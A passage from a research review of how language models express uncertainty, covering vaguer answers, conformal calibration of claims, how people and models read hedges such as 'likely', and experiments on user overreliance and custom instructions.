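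How vague the answer should be depends on what the reader values. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, argue that people who guess trade accuracy against informativity, or how much the guess narrows things down. On this view, "1961" and "1961 to 1963" are both reasonable, but a guess that skips a likelier option is not. Dorst (2022), in *good guesses*, notes that "Yale or Harvard" is a more natural guess than "Yale, Stanford, or NYU", which skips Harvard, even when the longer list has a probability of 70% and the shorter one 68%. "1961 or 1963" would be odd for the same reason. Probability alone can't determine how vague to be, because the least informative answers are always the most probable, as in the example "Some country will win the world cup" from *Guessing as Compression*.

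The wording also affects how much the answer covers. "The early 1960s" is a familiar phrase, but it includes 1960, to which the model assigns a low probability. In *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity*, Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect when sorting items into categories. Sets limited to a single named category were larger than sets that could combine several.

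### Answering at the level of detail a model knows

Models often give more detail than they can get right. ChatGPT gave the professor Mark Bils's date of birth as March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958 on different runs. The correct date is December 1, 1958, so each answer had the right year but the wrong month and day. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) use this example to argue that tests should accept correct answers at several levels of detail.

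They added vaguer answers to 12,452 questions, for an average of about three acceptable answers each. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any of them. Its informativeness is

exp(−λ(i − 1)),

where i is 1 for the most specific answer, 2 for the next and so on, and λ sets how quickly vaguer answers lose value. If "1961" is the first level for the bridge and "1961 to 1963" the second, their expected scores are 0.5 and 0.9 × exp(−λ). The vaguer answer scores higher if λ is below about 0.59. The formula makes the trade explicit, but somebody still has to decide how much the detail is worth.

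Yona and colleagues also tested a method that samples several answers and asks a model to write what they have in common, or "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. From the three dates for Bils, it should produce "1958". On PaLM 2-M, an older Google model, this reduced wrong answers from 50% to about 36%. Telling the model to decline when unsure did about as well, but it then declined about 20% of the questions, compared with 7% with the new method. About 20% of the new method's answers were correct but vaguer than the most specific reference answer, up from about 5%.

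But by these figures, the share of right answers at full detail fell from about 45% to 37%, so some users got a vaguer answer, or none, when the model would otherwise have been exactly right. Vague answers are also easier to guess. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could answer "Russia" to a question about a birthplace just because the person's name sounds Russian.

### Hedges and vague claims as sets of answers

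In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) argue that hedging, abstaining and answering vaguely all amount to giving a set of possible answers. They treat a claim as the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, in which it is true. The answer "1961 to 1963" is true in more worlds than "1961". "I don't know" corresponds to the set of all worlds, since it rules nothing out.

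To fit hedges into this scheme, they draw on Goodman (2024), in *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities*. A person can rank possible worlds by how far they depart from what the person considers normal. This produces nested sets called spheres. For the bridge, these could be 1961 alone, then 1961 and 1962, then 1961 to 1963, then all years. Each confidence level d picks out a sphere:

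Conf(d) = the smallest sphere whose probability is greater than d.

At a level of 0.4, the sphere contains only 1961. At 0.7 it contains 1961 and 1962, and at 0.85 it contains all three years. A model can then describe the sphere instead of adding a hedge. In the paper's example, a model asked for the largest US city answers "a coastal city" instead of "possibly Los Angeles". The vaguer answer is true, because New York, the largest by population, and Sitka, the largest by area, are both on the coast, but it tells the user little of what they wanted to know.

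"Probably 1961" and "the early 1960s" do not mean the same thing. If the bridge opened in 1962, "the early 1960s" is true, while "probably 1961" names the wrong year. Jiang and colleagues instructed their automatic grader to mark an answer wrong if it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge, and right if it gives a range that includes the reference answer.

The two phrases also leave out different information, so a reader can't work out one from the other. Suppose 1961 still has a probability of 0.5, but the other half is spread over the whole century. The hedge on 1961 would stay the same, but "1961 to 1963" would now be only slightly more than 50% likely. If the three years instead had a probability of 0.3 each, "1961 to 1963" would still be 90% likely, but there would be no reason to single out 1961.

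The philosophical basis is also disputed. Goodman rejects the standard view that a person's confidence in a claim is how likely they think it is to be true. In the bridge example, a claim gets a level of confidence only if it is true throughout the matching sphere. Every sphere contains 1961, so "1962" gets no confidence, despite a probability of 0.3. Confidence in this sense would be a poor basis for telling users how likely an answer is to be right. The method built on Goodman's argument doesn't depend on it, though, because the calibration step checks how often the finished claims are true.

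### Rewriting and calibrating the claims

Conformal Linguistic Calibration uses a five-step rewriting process to produce a series of increasingly vague claims for each question. It then uses questions with known answers to set how vague the answer should be.

1. The model answers the question 100 times, and a language model lists the distinct answers.
2. The software counts how many of the 100 samples match each one and starts a set with the most frequent.
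3. A language model adds the answers most similar to those already in the set. If the most frequent answer for the year of Brexit is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more common, because neighbouring years are easier to describe together.
4. For each set, GPT-4o writes a claim that covers the answers inside it and excludes the others.
5. The software picks the most specific claim whose set covers at least λ of the 100 samples.

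Here λ is a count of samples, not the weight in the informativeness formula. If the samples for the bridge matched the probabilities in the example, a λ of 50 would give the answer "1961", 80 would give "1961 or 1962" and 90 would give "1961 to 1963".

In step 4, the prompt presents the answers as the beliefs of a person who may be mistaken. Without this framing, the model often left out answers it treated as false. One of the researchers checked 53 of the resulting claims by hand. The claims covered 91% of the answers they were meant to cover, but 19% of the answers they covered should have been excluded.

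Because all 100 samples can be wrong, Jiang and colleagues use a calibration set to find values of λ that keep the error rate below a chosen limit. Ordinary conformal prediction would require a vaguer claim to be true whenever the more specific one is, but GPT-4o's claims don't always meet this condition, so they run a statistical test on each value of λ, as Quach and colleagues did for their sampling thresholds, and get the same kind of guarantee.

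### More true answers, less information

Jiang and colleagues applied the method to answers from Llama 3 8B on SimpleQA and Natural Questions. Accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range and rose as the claims became vaguer. When asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, the model most often answered Kyiv, which was wrong. "A major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, but "a major cultural and historical center in Ukraine" was right.

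The guarantees on SimpleQA were weak. An earlier version of the paper set error limits between 55% and 95%, so even the strictest limit guaranteed only 45% true answers. Making a claim vaguer helps only if the new wording happens to include the right answer, and that answer was probably often missing from all 100 samples because Llama 3 8B is a small model and SimpleQA is hard.

Even so, the vaguer answers were true more often than GPT-4o's precise ones, which were right 38.2% of the time. This comparison is weak evidence of knowledge, because the grader did not penalise vagueness. It was instructed to accept "Something" where the reference is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" as an answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*, so a model could score 100% without knowing anything. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that conformal methods that define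 correctness by entailment can accept incomplete or misleading answers.

Jiang and colleagues take the fact that accuracy stayed close to the guaranteed minimum as a sign that the method avoids trivially true answers, but a mixture of empty true claims and precise false ones could produce the same accuracy. Their separate test of how informative the claims were is better evidence. They measured how improbable each claim was according to another language model given the question, and this improbability fell steadily as λ rose. When they simply told Llama to be less specific, the answers quickly lost most of their information.

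The method also did much better on SimpleQA than abstention based on the same 100 samples. The comparison treated declining a given share of questions, such as 60%, as equal to covering the same share of samples on average. These are different kinds of loss, and the result does not show that users would prefer the vaguer answers.

Because sampling 100 answers takes a lot of computation, the researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 3,770 rewritten claims. Users can ask this model for a claim it "would guess" is true, or one about which it is "somewhat confident" or "confident". On claims from biographies, the share supported by Wikipedia rose with the requested confidence, while the original model followed these instructions inconsistently. The fine-tuned model left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level, but made claims vaguer when they were more doubtful.

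| Original claim | "Somewhat confident" | "Confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Kadegaon is in the Kolhapur district | Unchanged | It is in a district of Maharashtra, India |
| Tadashi Imai died in 1999 | He died between the 1960s and 2000 | The date is uncertain or not known |
| Carl Rackemann played 10 one-day internationals | The number is between 0 and 143 | The number is a positive integer |
| Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994 | He was born in 1994 | His birthday is not a common one |

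Naming the state is a useful fallback for Kadegaon, but "a positive integer" gives almost no information. The last claim about Díaz adds information that was not in the original, so it is not a vaguer version of it. The conformal guarantee does not cover these rewrites because the researchers calibrated the full sampling procedure on short questions.

### Vaguer claims in long answers

For each claim in a long answer, software can keep the full detail, make the claim vaguer or delete it. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 11,705 claims by GPT-5.4. A supported claim earned 1 point at full detail and 0.6 in a vaguer form. A deleted claim earned nothing, and an unsupported claim lost 1 point.

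| Treatment | Claims kept | Share supported | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Decline doubtful answers entirely | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Make doubtful claims vaguer or delete them | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |

Withholding whole answers was clearly the worst option, but making claims vaguer was only slightly better than deleting them. Going by the totals, the software made only about 260 claims vaguer and still deleted 620. Most of GPT-5.4's claims were well supported, so there was little to gain from changing them.

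Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, found a clearer advantage over deletion. Their method asks the model for its confidence in each claim. If this is too low, the model writes a series of vaguer versions, and the software keeps the most specific one that passes the threshold. They measure a claim's information by how many things of the same kind it could describe:

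information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of that kind).

The Wikidata database lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 for retained information and "born in England" 0.28, while deleting the birthplace scores 0. Averaged over all levels of retained information, vaguer answers had an error rate about 21% lower than deletion on biographies and 13% lower on a broader set of topics. These reductions are relative, so many errors could remain. In one test of gpt-oss-120b, the share of unsupported claims fell only from 81% to 64%, even though the answers lost about a quarter of their information.

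### When readers need the precise guess

Goren and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol judge which answers would be more useful to the person asking. It chose the vaguer version in 58 of 100 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. The result depended on the model that wrote the answer. The vaguer version won 18 of 20 comparisons and lost none for gpt-oss-120b, but won 3 and lost 12 for GPT-5.2. In many of those 12 losses, both versions were about equally correct, so the vaguer one removed detail without improving accuracy.

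A vaguer answer can also hurt readers when the precise guess is doubtful, if they have a way to check it. Suppose someone wants to find a report of the bridge's opening in a newspaper archive with one volume per year, and will open up to three volumes. If the model names 1961, 1962 and 1963 in order of probability, the reader has a 50% chance of finding the report in the first volume and an 80% chance within two. If the model writes only "1961 to 1963" and the reader picks among those volumes at random, the chances are 30% and 60%. Both readers have a 90% chance of finding it within three volumes, but the one without the order opens 2.1 volumes on average instead of 1.7. The loss is greater for names, because a reader told only "a playwright" has no particular person to look up.

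The range is more useful to a reader who only wants to know whether the bridge existed by 1965, because "1961, but I'm only 50% sure" doesn't show whether the other likely years are 1962 and 1963 or the 1980s. The model could serve both readers by writing "between 1961 and 1963, most likely 1961". Conformal Linguistic Calibration already identifies the most frequent answer before it widens the set, so including that answer would take no further sampling. The guarantee would still cover only the range, and "most likely" would need its own calibration test.

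## How people read expressed uncertainty and act on it

Suppose a model is right 85% of the time when it writes "very likely". The phrase helps readers if they take it to mean roughly 85%, trust the answer about that much, and check it when a mistake would matter. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately.

### What people and models mean by "likely"

Psychologists have asked people to put numbers on words like "likely" for more than fifty years. People give widely different numbers for the same word, but the averages are fairly similar across populations. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, recount that Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies of 52 expressions and found broad agreement between populations on most of them. The exception was "possible", which some people put near zero and others near 50%, so its average of about 37% fits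 few of them. People are also less precise about negative phrases such as "unlikely" than about positive ones.

Because of this spread, a hedge whose decisiveness is right for the average reader can still mislead many others.

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 expressions conveys, and repeated each question ten times. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave somewhat higher numbers than people for the other expressions. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average. For "likely" and "unlikely", the models' numbers were on average about 5 points higher than people's.

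If a model uses words the way it reads them, a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will take the risk to be lower than the model's estimate. But the 5-point difference is small compared with how much people disagree about a word like "possible", and some models are too inconsistent for the comparison to mean much. In a round-trip test, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked separately what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average and Mistral-7B by 27, slightly worse than always answering 50.

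*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine models choose suitable phrases to express a probability they have been given. Each prompt contained 100 simulated estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood or an allergic reaction, and the model picked one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 always picked the same phrase for the same numbers. Its choices were off by 8 points on average, judged by the probability ranges that experts attach to the phrases. Most of the other models, many of them small, were off by 24 to 41 points.

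All nine models tended to choose phrases that overstate the probability, though GPT-5.4 did so by only 1 point. Petridis and colleagues predict the opposite error. Both results can be right, because Petridis and colleagues had models read phrases rather than choose them, and the two studies used different reference values. But readers can't use these results to derive a simple rule for adjusting a model's wording up or down.

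The models did worse at describing how firm an estimate was. A risk of 35% is firmer if the estimates cluster around it than if they are scattered, but most models wrote "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" either way. Giving them the summary figures did not help, so the difficulty seems to be putting the numbers into words.

Chatbot users mostly need to know what an uncertainty phrase means when a model applies it to its own answer. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted several models to include such phrases and then gave each phrase the value that best predicted whether the answers were right. They compared these values with averages from earlier studies of people. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o on science questions.

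| Phrase | People's average | Fitted value for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| "almost certain" | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| "very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| "likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| "I think" | 0.630 | 0.710 |

The 11 values that Duan and colleagues list for GPT-4o probably show only how the phrases rank, not how often the answers were right. All of them are multiples of 1/31, and they run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers stretched them to fill the scale. The ranking is odd, with "I think" well ahead of "very likely". It may also be unstable, because the researchers fitted the values on only 300 questions per dataset and some phrases are rare.

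Duan and colleagues used the human averages to score the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the scores still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.41, so a reader who trusted its more confident phrases would have done worse than one who ignored them. The fitted values raised the AUROC to about 0.6.

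A model that knows English can interpret "very likely" as people do and still use the phrase for answers that are not very likely to be right. To use it well, the model must also be able to detect its own errors.

### Hedges in other languages

The same hedge can also have a different effect in translation. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models answer about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and add a phrase expressing how sure they were. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were weak, such as "I think". The share expressing near-certainty was 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. These differences match linguists' findings on how speakers of each language hedge.

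More hedging may not protect Japanese users. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's…", and the person chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. People relied more on replies with any phrase of confidence or doubt in Japanese than in English. Because the same people were tested in both languages, the difference can't come from comparing different groups.

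The researchers then estimated the risk of overreliance, which means accepting a model's wrong answers. They multiplied the share of strongly worded replies that people relied on by the share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong.

| Language | Relied on strong wording | GPT-4o wrong despite strong wording | Estimated overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
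| French | 55% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

Participants saw only the opening words of answers, so nobody in the study accepted a wrong answer. The estimate also combines reliance on geography questions with errors on a different set of questions, and it covers only strongly worded answers, which were less common in Japanese than in English. The risk per question may therefore differ less between languages than the last column suggests. The study gives better evidence that developers can't translate a hedge and expect the same caution from readers.

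### How explanations affect belief

Chatbots often answer without hedging, so readers have to judge the answer by its explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. They measured three models' confidence in their answers from token probabilities. They showed people each question with the model's answer and explanation, but not its confidence, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In the first experiment, 122 people each judged 40 answers with ordinary explanations.

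| Model and questions | Answers right | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the explanations could tell them apart only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better than others at judging the model's answers on it.

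People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, perhaps partly because Steyvers and colleagues included many hard questions to cover each model's whole range of confidence. Participants had little way of knowing that only about half the answers were right. The choice of questions doesn't explain people's low AUROC, though, because expecting too much of every answer would not change which answers a person trusts more.

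In the second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each explanation opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" to express low, medium or high confidence. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind, about nine words long, contained only the answer and the statement of confidence.

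People's confidence in an answer rose with each increase in the certainty of its wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with nine-word ones. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so "I am sure" appeared as often on low-confidence answers as on high-confidence ones.

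To estimate the effect of informative wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements where the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. For all three models, people's confidence in this subset was better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. The result agrees with Band and colleagues' test on readers, but it comes from a simulation. No participant used a model whose hedges were informative throughout, so it can't show whether people would learn to rely on such hedges or start to ignore them.

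Participants' answers did not become more accurate when their beliefs improved. They also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Accuracy did not improve in the subset with matching wording either, because most participants knew too little about the subjects to correct the model.

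The experiment may understate the value of a good hedge, because outside the laboratory someone who reads "I am not sure" can search the web. It may also overstate that value, because participants were asked for a probability after every answer, which makes people notice doubts that an ordinary user might skim past.

### First-person hedges and reliance

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with or without the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its replies contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. The improvement seemed to come from less overreliance, though some overreliance remained. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

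This experiment is closer to ordinary use than one that only asks for ratings, because people had to decide on an answer, but the questions were someone else's and did not concern their own health problems. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct responses.

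### Confidence labels and sources

A chatbot can also show its confidence outside the text, for example as a label under the answer. Warren and colleagues first interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 about such designs. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "85% confident" would mean. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

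Eight interviews can reveal misreadings but are too few to show how common they are. A survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month followed. About 95% reported checking its answers some of the time. They mostly looked for more information online or read the sources the chatbot gave. Asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common methods. Still, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice. These habits are self-reported, and people may be less careful than they remember or believe.

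The experiment had 5,151 participants. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. A control group saw the answer alone. The other participants also saw one of four displays below the answer: a confidence label, a percentage, a speech bubble with the confidence level, or a set of source icons. Some of these answers also had matching wording. The percentage was 85% for high confidence and 30% for low confidence.

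People who saw an indication of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those who saw an indication of low confidence. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by the same amount, so the indicator influenced people about as much as whether the answer was right. Both effects were small. Ratings with an indicator were often no different from those in the control group, and people were more sceptical about the medical answer whether it was right or wrong.

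The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right and asked again how much they trusted the chatbot. The differences between the types of indicator disappeared. Among participants who had seen a confidence level, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. People who know whether an answer is right no longer need an indicator, but users of a real chatbot seldom find out immediately after reading, so indicators may still be useful to them.

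Warren and colleagues also suggest that developers should err towards showing low confidence, because trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and 0.41 after low-confidence ones. But the high-confidence answers had made a better first impression, so opinions had further to fall.

The experiment assigned high and low confidence labels regardless of whether answers were right, so the labels contained no information about correctness. Participants also did not have to act on the answer. The experiment shows how a label changes first impressions of an unfamiliar chatbot, but it can't show whether an accurate label would help people decide which answers to use, which is the main practical question.

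### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

People can also respond to doubt by declining to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether AI advice affects their willingness to do so. Participants all received the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could leave a question blank or write "I don't know". The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

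In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

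| Experiment | Payment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Advice on request, with confidence ratings | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, with payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, with payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
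| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The advice replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers and also lowered the number of right answers, so some people must have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right. In the experiment with confidence ratings, average confidence without payment rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

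These payments work like Artificial Analysis' net score, so guessing can lose money. In the experiment with payment reminders, people with AI got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, which works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions. People without AI lost about 3 cents. When AI was available, payment made people ask for advice less often and get more questions right, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

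Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. Someone whose chatbot is usually right may reasonably expect it to know the colour of a turtle. In the experiments, people failed to notice when that expectation was mistaken, and a small payment only partly corrected this.

The questions also limit what the results imply for everyday use, because newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often answered most of them correctly. It is unknown whether people would give up "I don't know" as readily with an adviser they had seen make mistakes. The experiments did not compare hedged with unhedged advice, so they can't show whether "I'm not sure, but…" would have made people decline to answer more often. The scoring counted a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer, so some people may have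 kept doubts that the main figures don't reflect.

### Scrutiny in real conversations

Records of real conversations avoid the artificial tasks of an experiment, but they show only what people typed. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations. In 368,644 of them, the user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified each of these replies by whether the user went on without questioning the answer, asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed it. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases.

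Users questioned hedged answers only slightly more often than unhedged ones. The odds that a user would ask for support rather than accept the answer were 10% higher when it was hedged, and the odds of disputing it rather than accepting it were 4% higher. For example, if 10 users asked for support for every 100 who accepted an unhedged answer, about 11 would ask for every 100 who accepted a hedged one. In technical help conversations, hedges were associated with more requests for support but fewer disputes, which suggests that users there took the hedge as a prompt to investigate. The topic, type of request and stage of the conversation predicted users' reactions better than the features of the answer did, though neither set of factors predicted them well.

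These are correlations, and models may hedge more on hard questions, where users would have more reasons to ask for support anyway. The records also don't show whether a user opened a link, searched elsewhere or left because the answer seemed unreliable. A user who checked the answer on another site and then carried on would count as accepting it. The 28.7% therefore includes only visible scrutiny, and the true rate of checking could be much higher.

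Even users who want to check an answer may find few sources in it. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.3% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because only about two-thirds of the detected appeals were genuine in a small manual check. The second could be too low, because some links may be missing from the saved records. But an appeal to "experts" can make an answer sound well supported without giving the user anything to read.

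### Conformal sets and filtered answers

Conformal prediction produces lists of possible answers, called conformal sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) reports that people were more accurate with these sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same guarantee. Conformal sets vary in length, so a long one is also a sign that the case is doubtful.

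Zhang and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. On easy images, the sets helped people no more than the program's top guess or a short list of guesses, and sometimes less. They were more useful on images unlike those the program had learned from, especially when the sets were small.

Neither experiment tested filtered text. People who label an image can look at it and choose from the list, while someone who reads a filtered biography sees only the claims the filter kept and usually can't judge them just by reading them. Mohri and Hashimoto, Cherian and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Emmenegger and colleagues evaluated their methods with labelled claims or a language model's ratings, not with readers, so their results don't show whether users understand the guarantee or make better decisions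 because of it.

The interviews by Warren and colleagues suggest one likely misunderstanding. Someone who takes a percentage as the share of an answer that is accurate would conclude from "90%" on a biography of ten claims that about one claim is false. But the 90% is the chance that the whole answer is correct, so most such biographies should contain no false claims, while a few may contain several.

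It is also hard to predict whether filtering would make people trust an answer more or less. Filtered answers are shorter, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people have less confidence in short explanations than in long ones. But the remaining claims have no hedges, and Rathi and colleagues report that people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones.

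## What users ask for that neither approach supplies

A developer who adds hedges or a conformal filter to a chatbot decides for all its users how much doubt to show and how many errors to accept. In *Epistemic Alignment*, Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that users should be able to make these choices themselves, along with others about sources, viewpoints and presentation. They cite Yona and colleagues on hedging and Mohri and Hashimoto on filtering as progress that leaves this problem unsolved. They test neither method, so their case rests on argument and on evidence of what users request.

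### Ten challenges and a user profile

Clark and colleagues organise ten challenges under headings taken from philosophy. Epistemic responsibility covers the practices that lead to accurate beliefs, and how far the user or the company should be responsible for them. Epistemic personalisation covers the different ways people investigate a question. Testimonial reliability covers whatever helps someone decide whether to believe a source.

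| Dimension | Challenge | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Less need for prompting expertise | Good answers for people who don't know prompting techniques |
| Responsibility | Well-calibrated abstention | Declining neither too often nor too rarely |
| Responsibility | Range of viewpoints | Covering the relevant positions |
| Responsibility | Hedging language | Avoiding excessive neutrality |
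| Personalisation | Frame dependence | Adapting to context, such as local table manners |
| Personalisation | Ambiguity resolution | Clarifying questions with several valid answers |
| Personalisation | User attributes | Giving a security professional different password advice from a typical consumer |
| Personalisation | Minimising sycophancy | Not agreeing with the user's mistakes |
| Reliability | Effective routing | Using or recommending a better tool for the task |
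| Reliability | Citation verification | Citing sources that exist and support the claim |

The table follows the paper's text, although the caption of the paper's main diagram divides the challenges differently, into groups of three, four and three. "Hedging language" here means treating positions as equals when one has much more support, rather than the usual sense of marking a claim as doubtful.

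Clark and colleagues then describe each user with a profile:

profile = (error tolerance r, ranking of possible responses, choice of aids).

The error tolerance r, a number from 0 to 1, is based on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's distinction between error (holding a false belief) and ignorance (lacking a true one). At 0 the user wants as little false information as possible, and at 1 as much coverage as possible. The ranking records which presentation the user prefers, and the aids are yes-or-no choices about features such as citations. The system has a profile of the same form, and there is a problem if the distance between the two profiles exceeds some limit.

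The paper doesn't define the distance or the limit, and there is no obvious way to add a gap in error tolerance to a missing citation. But r can be made precise with the reasoning behind Kalai and colleagues' confidence thresholds. If acting on a false answer costs the user e and passing up a true one costs m, an answer is worth using when its probability p of being right satisfies

p > e/(e + m).

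If e is the harm from an error and m is the harm from a missed answer, the highest chance of error a user should accept is r = m/(e + m). The user's threshold for acting on an answer is therefore a 1 − r chance that it is correct. If an error is 1.5 times as harmful as a missed answer, r is 0.4 and the threshold is 60%. If an error is 19 times as harmful, r is 0.05 and the threshold is 95%.

The same person may need 60% when choosing a film and 95% when checking the dose of a drug. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that people's aims vary with circumstances, but their profile gives each user only one r. Users would need to set r for each question or type of question.

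### What people write in custom instructions

Chatbot users can save custom instructions, which the software adds to every conversation. To find out what people ask for, Clark and colleagues searched four Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Claude for posts from the previous two years. GPT-4o mini extracted 128 instructions from the replies, and GPT-4o labelled the challenges that each one addressed. Of these instructions, 92.1% addressed at least one challenge and 80.3% addressed several. (The percentages fit 127 instructions better than 128, but the difference is trivial.)

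People most often tried to switch off a default behaviour. One instruction was "Skip disclaimers about your expertise level", and others banned apologies or American units. The paper doesn't report how many people objected to disclaimers. Some users wanted more caution. One told the model to admit when it couldn't answer with high confidence.

Users can reasonably want to remove disclaimers and still want to know when the model is guessing, because a disclaimer that appears on every answer doesn't help them find the doubtful ones. But a model told to skip disclaimers may also drop the hedges that mark real uncertainty.

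Other users told the model to act as an expert or invented settings for it. One defined three levels of verbosity, and another wrote "temperature: 0.2" in the instructions. Temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. The software applies it outside the model, so writing a value in the prompt doesn't change it, and the user may never find out.

The results support the framework less strongly than Clark and colleagues believe. People who post long custom instructions on Reddit are probably more demanding than typical users. GPT-4o also had to choose from the ten challenges, so the analysis could not reveal any others. The labels are broad enough to cover opposite requests. For example, an instruction to "remain neutral" counts under hedging language, although that challenge is about avoiding excessive neutrality.

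Two experts checked the labels and agreed closely with each other (kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the paper doesn't report how many labels they judged correct. The study shows that some people want control over these things, though it can't show how common this is or whether the instructions improved anyone's answers.

### The case against a single default

The paper's argument can be set out as four premises.

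1. Users differ in the errors they will accept.
2. Products give them all much the same default.
3. Models interpret free-text requests for something else unpredictably.
4. Users can't check whether a model followed their request.

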